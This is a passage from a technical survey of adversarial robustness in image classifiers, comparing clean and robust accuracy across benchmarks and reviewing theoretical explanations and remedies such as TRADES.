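| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 | 2.2 to 15.8 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 | 0.8 to 7.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 | 6.9 to 21.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | −0.4 to 20.5 | 17.9 |

The last column shows how far clean accuracy falls below that of the best ordinary classifier. Someone choosing a classifier today can pick any architecture, so this gap is the accuracy they give up in practice by choosing a robust one. It combines the effect of adversarial training with the effect of a weaker architecture, and the best ordinary classifiers were often trained on huge additional image collections.

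The exact matches probably understate the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself, because many of the robust CIFAR networks trained on extra images and their ordinary counterparts didn't. The smallest drop on CIFAR-100, 6.9 points, appears to belong to a WideResNet-28-10 with 73.9% clean accuracy that trained on 50 million additional synthetic images. Its baseline trained on only the 50,000 original images. Without synthetic images, the same architecture loses about 21 points, as the previous table shows.

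For some ImageNet architectures, *VanillaBench* also takes its baseline accuracy from the original training recipe, although newer recipes for the same architecture do better. A robust network trained with a modern recipe can therefore appear to lose almost no clean accuracy. This may explain the one ImageNet network that beats its baseline, by 0.4 points.

### The most robust networks available

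The robust networks on the public leaderboards date from 2024 or earlier. These are the leaders in each setting:

| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7 | 73.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse | 95.5 | 87.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.2 | 42.7 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.8 | 62.1 |

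MeanSparse modifies a network after adversarial training. The two robust accuracies in its rows come from AutoAttack alone and are probably somewhat too high. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, a MeanSparse network scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but stronger attacks designed around the modification cut this to 73.1%. For this reason RobustBench also reports the "best known" robust accuracy, the lowest figure that any reliable attack has produced. The gap was larger for one network that combines a WideResNet with a differential equation solver, which fell from 71.3% under AutoAttack to 64.2%.

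The WideResNet-34-10 that Mądry and colleagues published has 87.1% clean and 44.0% robust accuracy on the same CIFAR-10 leaderboard. The current leader, which was trained on 300 million synthetic images, is 6.5 points more accurate on clean images and almost 30 points more accurate under attack.

The clean accuracy that the leader lost by training for robustness is unknown, because *VanillaBench* found no published accuracy for a WideResNet-94-16 with ordinary training. The leader's 93.7% is only about a point below the accuracy of the ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 on the leaderboard, but that network is much smaller and was trained without synthetic images. The best ordinarily trained classifier on CIFAR-10 reaches 99.5%.

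Some CIFAR-100 entries on the RobustBench leaderboard mix the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one, and have much higher clean accuracy at a similar level of robustness. One such pair has 83.1% clean and 41.8% robust accuracy and another has 85.2% and 38.7%, compared with 75.2% and 42.7% for the leading single network.

Measuring how much clean accuracy a network loses by being made robust requires comparing it with an ordinary network of the same kind. Comparing robust networks with each other, as on a leaderboard, can hide the trade-off, because better networks often improve on both clean accuracy and robustness. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes new measurements of robust ImageNet networks at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Two of them have the same Swin-B architecture. One has 75.3% clean accuracy and 38.8% under AutoAttack, and the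 other, from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, has 79.1% and 53.1%. With only 1,000 test images, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, but the second network's lead in robustness is far larger than that and comes from better training.

The trade-off is easier to see when researchers test methods under identical conditions. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) covers more than twenty methods that speed up adversarial training by using attacks that need less computation. On CIFAR-100, SSAT had one of the highest clean accuracies, 66.8%, but only 18.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. GAT, also among the highest in clean accuracy, had 65.5% and 22.1%. On Tiny-ImageNet, SSAT had 59.8% and 11.9%. High clean accuracy after adversarial training can thus mean that the training was too weak to make the network robust.

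### How the cost grows with the budget

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at each of three ℓ∞ budgets. They measured each network's robust accuracy at its own training budget, using Adaptive Auto Attack, a faster relative of AutoAttack.

| Budget | PGD training, clean (%) | PGD training, robust (%) | TRADES, clean (%) | TRADES, robust (%) |
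|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 94.2 | 83.0 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| 4/255 | 91.8 | 72.0 | 90.4 | 73.5 |
| 8/255 | 87.2 | 51.8 | 85.7 | 54.1 |

Clean accuracies can be compared across rows, but robust accuracies can't, because the attacker is stronger in the lower rows. With PGD training, each additional level of perturbation on the 0 to 255 scale lowers clean accuracy by about 1.2 points, both between 2 and 4 levels and between 4 and 8.

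The series has no ordinary network at a budget of zero, but extending the line to zero gives about 96.5%, close to the 96.0% in *VanillaBench*. On this evidence, even a small budget lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The drop at 2/255 is small, though, at 1.8 points from the 96.0% baseline and 0.6 points from RobustBench's 94.8% baseline.

Clean accuracy also falls as the ℓ2 budget grows, as in the ResNet-50 results of Sanyal and colleagues.

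The loss in clean accuracy also depends on which images the network is trained on. Lee and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training, then trained new networks on only the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest. They tested these networks on the usual test set.

| Training images | Ordinary training (%) | Budget 2/255 (%) | Budget 4/255 (%) | Budget 8/255 (%) |
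|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.5 | 75.7 | 69.7 | 61.6 |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.6 | 45.5 | 32.2 | 19.9 |

Hard and easy images are almost equally useful for ordinary training. With adversarial training, even the smallest perturbation budget lowers clean accuracy by 32 points when the network learns from the hard images, but by only 3 points when it learns from the easy ones. At 8/255, the network trained on hard images had a robust accuracy of 8.7%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

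The hard images still help clean accuracy when they are part of the full training set. Removing the 10,000 hardest images lowered clean accuracy at 8/255 from 87.2% to 84.7% and raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4%. The choice of training images, like the choice of perturbation budget, therefore involves a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

### What noise costs

The best-known measurements for noise injection come from Cohen and colleagues (2019), who used the same noise level σ in training and in the vote over noisy copies. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 is a standard deviation of about 64 gray levels, which makes an image look very grainy.

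| Noise level σ | CIFAR-10, ResNet-110, clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet, ResNet-50, clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | not tested |
| 0.25 | 77 | 67 |
| 0.5 | 66 | 57 |
| 1 | 47 | 44 |

An ordinary ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of about 76% on ImageNet, so the drop is roughly 9 points at σ = 0.25, 19 at σ = 0.5 and 32 at σ = 1. On CIFAR-10, where an ordinary ResNet-110 reaches about 93%, the drop is already 10 points at σ = 0.12.

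Smoothing provides guarantees but has lower clean accuracy than adversarial training. At σ = 0.5, the smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier had 66% clean accuracy and was provably correct on 43% of test images against every ℓ2 perturbation up to 0.5. The 20 robust networks in *VanillaBench* for the same perturbation limit average 91.8% clean accuracy, about 26 points higher, and 76.4% accuracy under AutoAttack. The 43% and 76.4% are not directly comparable because the first is proven and the second is measured with AutoAttack.

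These numbers measure the accuracy lost when noise is used in both training and prediction. They are a poor guide to noise injection as a training method alone, because the vote blurs the class regions a second time, and because a network that needs to classify very grainy images must train on them, while noise injection can use a much lower σ. Weak noise may reduce clean accuracy only slightly, even in a network without a vote. When Yang and colleagues mixed noise images into mixup training, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only 1.6 points.

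### Corrupted photographs

Blur, fog, sensor noise and compression also change images, without an attacker. CIFAR-10-C applies such corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test set at five levels of severity, and other datasets have similar versions. A network that loses some accuracy on clean images might be worth using if it were more accurate on corrupted ones.

Adversarial training doesn't deliver this benefit in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, who tested their networks without an attacker on images corrupted at the highest severity. Accuracy fell from 77.0% to 69.6% on CIFAR-10, from 55.0% to 43.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 35.2% to 19.5% on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the drop is between half and two thirds as large as the drop on clean images, so adversarial training narrows the gap between clean and corrupted images mainly by lowering accuracy on the clean ones.

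Models trained with noise can have higher clean accuracy. NoisyMix, which combines noise injection with data augmentation and a penalty for unstable predictions, is near the top of the RobustBench leaderboard for corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Its WideResNet-28-4 has 96.7% accuracy on clean images and 92.8% on corrupted ones. It is more accurate on clean images than the larger, ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on the adversarial leaderboard. This result doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the noise, since augmentation alone often improves accuracy on both kinds of image.

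### When the cost disappears

Robust training can leave clean accuracy unchanged even when robustness is hard to achieve. For the two Gaussian clouds in the first section, the line halfway between them gives the highest clean accuracy and, for any ℓ2 budget below 1, also the highest robust accuracy.

On such data, adversarial training can even raise clean accuracy, because an ordinary network may also fit the training points that fall on the wrong side of the line. An extreme example is a classifier that gives each new point the label of its nearest training example. With plenty of data, it reaches 96.6% accuracy on the two clouds, against 97.7% for the line. A budget large enough to remove the small islands around the stray points could recover up to 1.1 percentage points. Adversarial training gained more than that on the spirals.

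Gains in clean accuracy are harder to find on images. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues reported that adversarial training reduced an MNIST network's clean error from 0.94% to 0.84%. That is ten fewer mistakes on 10,000 test images, which is about as much as the result could vary by chance.

For the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, *VanillaBench* lists a robust network with clean accuracy 0.4 points higher than its ordinary counterpart's, but the two have different architectures. All nine networks whose counterpart has the same architecture lose accuracy, and the smallest loss is 0.8 points. Their average loss is 4.0 points, the lowest of the four settings, which is consistent with the relatively weak attacker in this one.

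A small training set doesn't prevent the loss of accuracy either, at least on photographs. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, a budget of 8/255 lowered clean accuracy by 16.8 points when the network learned from the 10,000 easiest images, and by 7.6 to 8.8 points, depending on the baseline, when it learned from all 50,000. The spirals also have few training points, but those points cover a two-dimensional region densely, while even 50,000 photographs leave almost all of a 3,072-dimensional space empty.

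## Why does clean accuracy fall, and must it?

Adversarial training can lower clean accuracy in at least four ways. It makes a network ignore useful features that an attacker could reverse, moves the decision boundary away from the Bayes classifier's, needs more data than ordinary training, and makes the network's predictions less decisive. For photographs, the shortage of data is the best-supported explanation, and nobody has shown that the loss is unavoidable. The simpler boundary mostly accompanies the loss for photographs rather than causing it, but it is the direct cause in some other problems.

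### Clues that an attacker can reverse

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a distribution on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input contains two kinds of clue:

- One strong coordinate equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak coordinates comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

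With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak coordinate matches the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak coordinate by that much against the label. The weak coordinates then have the same distribution as those of the opposite class, and the sign of their average is right only 0.1% of the time. The same attack can't change the sign of the strong coordinate, which is 1 away from zero.

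If a classifier's clean error is δ, its robust accuracy against this attacker is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, the cap is 19δ because the classifier can't tell clean inputs from attacked ones when the strong coordinate and the weak ones point to different classes. They disagree on 5% of clean inputs, where the weak coordinates are right, and on 95% of attacked inputs, where the strong coordinate is right.

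Suppose a classifier has 99% clean accuracy. It is wrong on 1% of the data, so it can follow the strong coordinate on at most a fifth of the conflicting inputs, which make up 5% of the data. Under attack, it follows the strong coordinate on at most a fifth of 95% of the inputs, which caps its accuracy at 19%. With 96% clean accuracy, the cap rises to 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong coordinate has 95% accuracy with or without the attacker.

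The cap applies to every classifier, so more data doesn't help. But it holds only for this distribution, and only when the budget is at least 2η, the distance between the two classes' means in each weak coordinate. Robustness lowers clean accuracy by about five points here because Tsipras and colleagues chose a strong coordinate that is wrong 5% of the time.

An experiment on MNIST suggests that real data contain similar clues. Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier gave weight to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while a robust one ignored them. They could also make a linear classifier robust without adversarial training by restricting it to the well-correlated pixels. Adding weakly correlated pixels raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robustness.

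Clean accuracy can fall with unlimited data on ordinary Gaussian classes too. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, compares the best classifiers for two equally common classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. Both are linear. The best one on clean data has the weight vector Σ⁻¹μ, and the best one under an ℓ2 attack has the weight vector

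$$(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,\qquad \text{where}\quad \tau\,\|(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu\|=\varepsilon$$

The number τ grows with the budget and reduces the weight of coordinates with little spread. Suppose the means are (1, 0.2) and (−1, −0.2), with a standard deviation of 1 in x₁ and 0.1 in x₂. On clean data x₂ separates the classes better, because its means lie two standard deviations from zero, while those of x₁ lie only one. But an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can easily flip the sign of x₂. For that budget, τ is 0.85.

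| Classifier | Weight vector | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on clean data | (1, 20) | 98.7 | 1.2 |
| Best under attack | (0.54, 0.23) | 86.1 | 70.6 |

Robustness lowers clean accuracy by 12.6 points here, although both boundaries are straight lines. If the spread is the same in every direction, the two weight vectors are parallel and clean accuracy does not fall, as with the round clouds in the first section.

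### Moving the boundary

Morris and colleagues bound the distance between the best boundary under attack and the Bayes boundary. The bound is of order ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth and of order √ε if it has corners.

The two rates come from weighing a shorter boundary against extra clean errors. Cutting back a corner by a distance r shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to r, which lowers the error under attack by about εr. The cut changes the label of an area proportional to r². Near the Bayes boundary, the difference between the two class densities is also proportional to r, so the cut adds about r³ to the clean error. The two effects balance when r is about √ε. On a smooth curved boundary, a shift of s lowers the error under attack by about εs and adds about s² to the clean error, both per unit of length, so the effects balance when s is about ε.

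The loss of clean accuracy is therefore much smaller than the shift. It is of order ε² per unit of length on a smooth boundary and ε^1.5 at a corner, so halving a small budget should cut the loss on a smooth boundary to a quarter. Photographs don't seem to follow this pattern. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Lee and colleagues, clean accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the budget. The disc example would predict a proportional loss, because its labels are certain right up to the border, so every relabeled point is an error.

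Morris and colleagues exclude classes with such sharp borders by assuming that the class densities are continuous and that the difference between them grows steadily with distance from the Bayes boundary. Their result for a finite training set also requires both classes to occur everywhere in the region the data cover, but classes of photographs hardly overlap.

The bound on the distance may also be too loose to be useful. For a smooth boundary, it is proportional to both ε and the number of coordinates. With 3,072 coordinates and an ℓ2 budget of ε = 0.5, it would be 1,536 if the remaining constant were 1. No two CIFAR-10 images are more than about 55 apart, so the bound rules out nothing unless that constant is very small.

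The number of samples required limits the finite-data result even more. The proof needs training points so dense that some land in every ball of radius roughly ε². The number of such balls grows exponentially with dimension, so 50,000 images leave almost all of them empty. Photographs probably vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, which would reduce the number of balls to fill, but the theorem assumes data that fill the whole space. The result is therefore good evidence that the displacement is small for low-dimensional problems with plenty of data, but it doesn't explain the accuracy loss on image classifiers.

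### Too little data

A classifier can need many more examples to be robust than to be accurate. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for two round Gaussian classes with means θ and −θ. Suppose the data have 10,000 coordinates, each coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, and the noise in each has a standard deviation of 6. The learner reverses the sign of the training examples from class −1, averages all the examples to estimate θ, and uses the estimate as its weight vector.

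With a single training example, this classifier has about 99.7% clean accuracy, because the errors in its 10,000 weights mostly cancel out. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 can exploit all of those errors together, which cuts accuracy to about 28%. With five training examples, accuracy under the same attack is about 99%.

In this model, the number of examples needed for robustness grows like ε²√d, while one is still enough for clean accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues also prove that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, any algorithm has an expected robust error of almost one half, about the same as giving every input the same label.

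This theorem explains low robust accuracy but not a fall in clean accuracy, because the best boundary for these classes is the same with or without an attacker, and extra examples bring the learner closer to it in either case.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie et al., 2020) shows how a shortage of data can also raise clean error, even when every label is correct and a perfectly accurate and robust rule exists. In its simplest example, the learner predicts a number, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, and has to find the three weights, whose true values are (1, 0, 1).

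1. The only training input is (0, 0, 1), whose correct value is 1. Many weight vectors fit it, and the learner picks the shortest, (0, 0, 1). Its only mistake is in w₁, which is off by 1.
2. The trainer adds the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct value, 1. The shortest weight vector that fits both inputs is (0.5, 0.5, 1).
3. The error in w₁ has dropped from 1 to 0.5, but the error in w₂ has risen from 0 to 0.5.

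If x₂ varies much more than x₁ in the data, the new mistake is worse than the old one. With a variance of 1 for x₁ and 10 for x₂, the average squared error on new inputs rises from 1 to 2.75. If both variances are 1, it falls from 1 to 0.5. A third input that determines the remaining direction would eliminate the error.

Their other example is a staircase-shaped function with a few training points. An ordinary fit to those points is a nearly straight line that stays close to the staircase everywhere. Adding correctly labeled copies just to the left and right of each point forces the curve to be flat there. The smoothest curve that does this is far from the staircase where data are rare, so the robust fit here is more complex than the ordinary one. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, in their linear setting, a large increase in clean error is possible only if the true function is more complex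 than the ordinary fit.

On this account, the accuracy loss should shrink as the training set grows, and it did in their CIFAR-10 experiments. But Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when training data were scarce, mainly on MNIST, and lowered it when data were plentiful. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) also cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that more data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models.

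Work by Min and colleagues, which Raghunathan and colleagues summarize, may reconcile these findings. For a weak attacker, Min and colleagues prove that the loss in clean accuracy first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero. If the attacker is strong enough to change the correct answer, the loss never disappears. Whether an experiment shows the loss growing or shrinking would depend on the dataset and the attacker's budget.

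The best evidence that photograph classifiers have too little training data is that adversarial training barely lowers clean accuracy on the training images. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020; not the group that measured boundary thickness) trained CIFAR-10 networks with and without an attacker. The ordinary network had 100% clean accuracy on its training images and 93.8% on test images. The network trained with PGD had 99.8% and 83.5%, so it lost about ten points of clean accuracy on test images and almost none on training images. Under attack, it classified about 93% of its training images correctly, against 43.5% of test images.

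The CIFAR-100 network in the previous section, trained on 50 million synthetic images, suggests that extra data also help. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also stresses the amount of training data, based on networks whose output can't change faster than their input.

Some of the missing data doesn't need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split a classifier's error under attack into how often a perturbation changes the prediction and its ordinary error. Only the ordinary error depends on the labels.

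### Less decisive networks

In *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, Wen, Li and Jia (2020) trained ResNet-56 networks on CIFAR-10 with three ℓ∞ perturbation budgets, the largest four times the smallest. For each test image, they subtracted the highest logit among the other classes from the true class's logit, so a negative gap means the network misclassified the image. With larger budgets, the gaps clustered more closely around zero, clean accuracy fell and robust accuracy rose.

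Wen and colleagues trace the fall in clean accuracy to the network's layers. Each layer stretches its input by different factors in different directions, and adversarial training made these factors more equal. A layer that stretches all directions equally can't easily reduce the effect of an attack while preserving the difference between a cat and a dog. The researchers conjecture that the network therefore reduces both, and that more test images end up slightly on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

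Small gaps alone can't explain the extra errors, though. Suppose the gaps are roughly Gaussian, with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 6. About 5% are then negative, and the network misclassifies those inputs. Dividing every logit by ten reduces the average to 1 and the standard deviation to 0.6, so the network is much less confident but misclassifies the same 5%. Errors increase only if the average shrinks proportionally more than the standard deviation. If both were 1, for example, about 16% of the gaps would be negative. An explanation of the extra errors must therefore show why the average falls relative to the standard deviation, meaning that the network distinguishes the classes less well.

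"Near the boundary" here means that the gap is small, not that the image is close to the boundary in pixel space. Paiton and colleagues measured that adversarial training moves the boundary away from the images in pixel space. The gap can still be small, because distance also depends on how fast the gap changes. An image with a gap of 1 in a network whose gap changes by 1 per unit of distance is about 1 unit from the boundary, while an image with a gap of 10 in a network whose gap changes by 100 per unit is about 0.1 units away.

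Wen and colleagues also found that stronger adversarial training reduced the difference between training and test loss. This seems to contradict the large differences in accuracy that Yang and colleagues reported, but Wen and colleagues compared larger budgets with smaller ones, whereas Yang and colleagues compared adversarial with ordinary training. A larger budget makes the training images harder to fit, which can narrow the difference without improving performance on new images.

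### Could a network be both accurate and robust?

Yang and colleagues argue that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy isn't inherent, because images of different classes lie much farther apart than an attacker can move them. They measured these distances in the ℓ∞ norm on four datasets, including Restricted ImageNet, which contains a subset of the ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Usual budget |
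|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

An attacker can make two images of different classes identical only if they are at most twice the budget apart. Every distance in the table is larger than that. The distances for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few duplicated or very noisy images.

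They then prove that if any two classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier has perfect accuracy under every attack of size up to r. This classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. If an attacker moves an image by at most r, the image is still within r of its own class and, by the triangle inequality, at least r from every other class. Its own class is therefore still the nearest, or at worst tied.

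This classifier measures the distance to every possible image of a class, and nobody has all of those images. If we replace the classes with the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbor rule. That rule is correct and robust on the training set, but the theorem doesn't show that the training image nearest to a new image belongs to the same class. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the measured distances don't guarantee perfect accuracy on the whole distribution. They expect pairs of images that are very close together but belong to different classes to be too rare to appear in a test set.

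The distances in the table are weaker evidence than they look, because a finite sample in high dimensions is always sparse. Suppose we made 50,000 images the size of CIFAR-10 images by drawing every color value at random between 0 and 1, and labeled them by coin toss. The closest two images with different labels would be about 0.9 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, farther than the classes in the table, yet no classifier could do better than guessing on new images. The table therefore shows that a network can fit these training sets robustly, as the network trained with PGD nearly did, but not that a network can be robust on new images without losing accuracy.

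Human vision is stronger evidence for the same conclusion. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that typical perturbations are meant to be imperceptible, so people are both accurate and robust classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use fragile clues that people ignore. If so, human vision shows that a robust classifier can be as accurate as a person, but not that it can be as accurate as the best ordinary network.

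Yang and colleagues also respond to the example of Tsipras and colleagues. Its classes overlap, because Gaussian distributions have no edge and the strong coordinate is sometimes wrong, and the attack has to be as large as the distance between the class means. The distances in the table suggest that photographs are different. Even so, part of the explanation still holds. Tsipras and colleagues note that a network may use fragile clues even if sturdier ones would be enough. Adversarial training removes the fragile clues, and with too little data the network may not find replacements.

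Part of the loss in clean accuracy may be avoidable even when some errors under attack are not. In Frank's example, where the probability of class +1 jumps from 25% to 75% at zero, many different boundary points give the same 47.5% error under attack with a budget of 0.3. Switching at 0 gives a clean error of 25%, while switching at 0.3 gives 32.5%, and adversarial training does not favor one over the other. An objective that used clean error to break ties would choose 0 over 0.3, lowering clean error by 7.5 points without any loss of robustness.

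Frank also bounds the loss of clean accuracy for one-dimensional data. Suppose the Bayes classifier and the classifier that is best under attack each predict +1 on M intervals, and corresponding endpoints differ by at most the attack budget ε. The clean error then rises by at most 4εMK, where K is the highest density of either class, so the loss is small when ε is small compared with 1/(MK).

### Does the simpler boundary cause the loss?

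Clean accuracy falls in the disc and island examples because the classifier makes errors on clean data that allow a shorter boundary or fewer boundary points. More generally, the perimeter identity of Bungert and colleagues implies that an optimal classifier under attack loses clean accuracy only when this reduces its nonlocal perimeter, one measure of how complex the boundary is.

By other measures, such as number of pieces or curvature, boundary simplification and accuracy loss can occur separately. In Kumano's Gaussian example, clean accuracy drops by 12.6 points while the boundary remains a single straight line, although its nonlocal perimeter falls from 1.95 to 0.31 because the line turns towards a direction with less data nearby. In the staircase example of Raghunathan and colleagues, clean error rises while the fitted curve becomes more complicated. On the spirals of Piwek and colleagues,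 the boundary loses pieces and clean accuracy rises.

For photographs, training accuracy is the most useful evidence of whether adversarial training lowers accuracy by dropping small class regions, as in the island example. If it did, the network would misclassify the training images in those regions. The PGD network of Yang and colleagues misclassified only 0.2% of its CIFAR-10 training images. Its boundary separated the classes where it had examples, but it was in the wrong place for many images it had never seen. Dropped regions could matter more on Restricted ImageNet, where the PGD network lost 3.1 points of clean accuracy on test images and 1.5 on training images. Some other adversarially trained networks also misclassify part of their training set.

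Yang and colleagues also measured how steeply each network's output changes. For each test image, they searched within the budget for the perturbation that changes the output most per unit of ℓ∞ distance, then averaged the resulting rates. These are their CIFAR-10 results, with accuracy under attack measured by 10-step PGD at a budget of 0.031. The two regularization methods penalize large gradients and departures from linearity in the loss near the images. In TRADES, β is the weight on keeping the output steady.

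| Training | Steepness | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 425.7 | 93.8 | 0.0 |
| Locally linear regularization | 94.7 | 91.4 | 22.1 |
| Gradient regularization | 28.5 | 80.7 | 21.3 |
| PGD | 26.2 | 83.5 | 43.5 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 28.0 | 85.0 | 43.7 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.1 | 84.5 | 48.6 |
| TRADES, β = 6, with dropout | 8.1 | 84.7 | 52.3 |

Steeper networks tend to be more accurate on clean images, but steepness doesn't determine accuracy. Three networks with a steepness between 26 and 29 differ by more than four points in clean accuracy, while reducing steepness from 28 to 8 with TRADES and dropout barely lowers it. On SVHN, adding dropout to PGD training lowered steepness from 16.5 to 11.7 and raised clean accuracy from 91.7% to about 93%.

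These figures describe the output function, not the shape of the boundary, so they are indirect evidence about simplification. Together with the training accuracies, they suggest that on CIFAR-10 the same training causes both the flatter boundary and the lower clean accuracy. The network has to give one answer throughout a ball around each image, and it has too few images to learn where the boundary should run between the balls. Simplification itself lowers clean accuracy when the perturbation budget is large compared with the width of the class regions, because the network then has to give up some of those regions.

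## What reduces the cost?

Extra training data and softer labels for hard images give the clearest improvements. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they raise robust accuracy by about one to three points and lower clean accuracy by less than one point, if at all. Most other remedies raise one kind of accuracy but lower the other, and some that seem to avoid this tradeoff under a weak attack lose most of their gains under a strong one.

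A remedy improves the trade-off only if it raises clean or robust accuracy without lowering the other. If it raises clean accuracy but lowers robustness, it may be no better than training with a smaller perturbation budget. The robust accuracies below are for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and come from AutoAttack or Adaptive Auto Attack unless another attack is named.

### TRADES: a separate weight for the boundary

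*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into the clean error and the boundary error, which is the share of data that the classifier gets right but that lies within the attack budget of the boundary. The boundary error equals the budget times the nonlocal perimeter of Bungert and colleagues. TRADES, the training method based on this split, gives the boundary error its own weight, β.

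Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict with data spread evenly along a line, where the two classes alternate in stripes as wide as the attacker's budget. The Bayes classifier has no clean error, but an attacker can flip its prediction at every point, so its boundary error is 1. A classifier that always answers +1 is wrong on half the data and has no boundary error, because no attack can change its answer. If the objective is clean error plus β times boundary error, the total is β for the Bayes classifier and 0.5 for the constant one, so the Bayes classifier has the lower total only when β is below 0.5.

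The weight can also break ties. In the earlier island example, dropping the island gave the same error under attack as keeping its middle third. With β slightly below 1, keeping the middle third becomes the better choice, and clean error is 4% instead of 6%.

A network can't train on these errors directly, so TRADES replaces them with smooth losses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

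Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one such list is from another. The attack searches for the perturbation that changes the prediction most, regardless of the correct label. It has to start slightly away from the image, because at the image itself the divergence and its gradient are zero.

Suppose two networks both give the correct class a probability of 60% on the worst perturbed copy of an image. On the clean image, network A gives it 90% and network B only 70%. PGD training assigns both the same loss, 0.51. TRADES gives the lower loss to A when β = 1 (0.33 against 0.38) and to B when β = 6 (0.49 against 1.46). A large β therefore favors a network whose predictions change little under perturbation, even if it is less confident on clean images.

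Zhang and colleagues varied β for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy with 20-step PGD.

| β | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 0.4 | 87.9 | 41.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 2 | 85.2 | 48.2 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

Changing β only moves the network along the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, and each added point of robustness takes a larger loss of clean accuracy as β grows. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robustness by 18.2, while raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raises robustness by only 6.0.

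Whether TRADES also beats PGD training depends on the experiment. With a WideResNet-34-10 and β = 1, Zhang and colleagues got 88.6% clean accuracy and 49.1% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. In the AutoAttack tests of *Robust Alignment*, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with TRADES had 0.9 points more robust accuracy and 3.3 points less clean accuracy than one trained with PGD. On Tiny-ImageNet, a WideResNet-28-10 gained 3.4 points of clean accuracy from TRADES at the same robustness.

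### Margins wider than necessary

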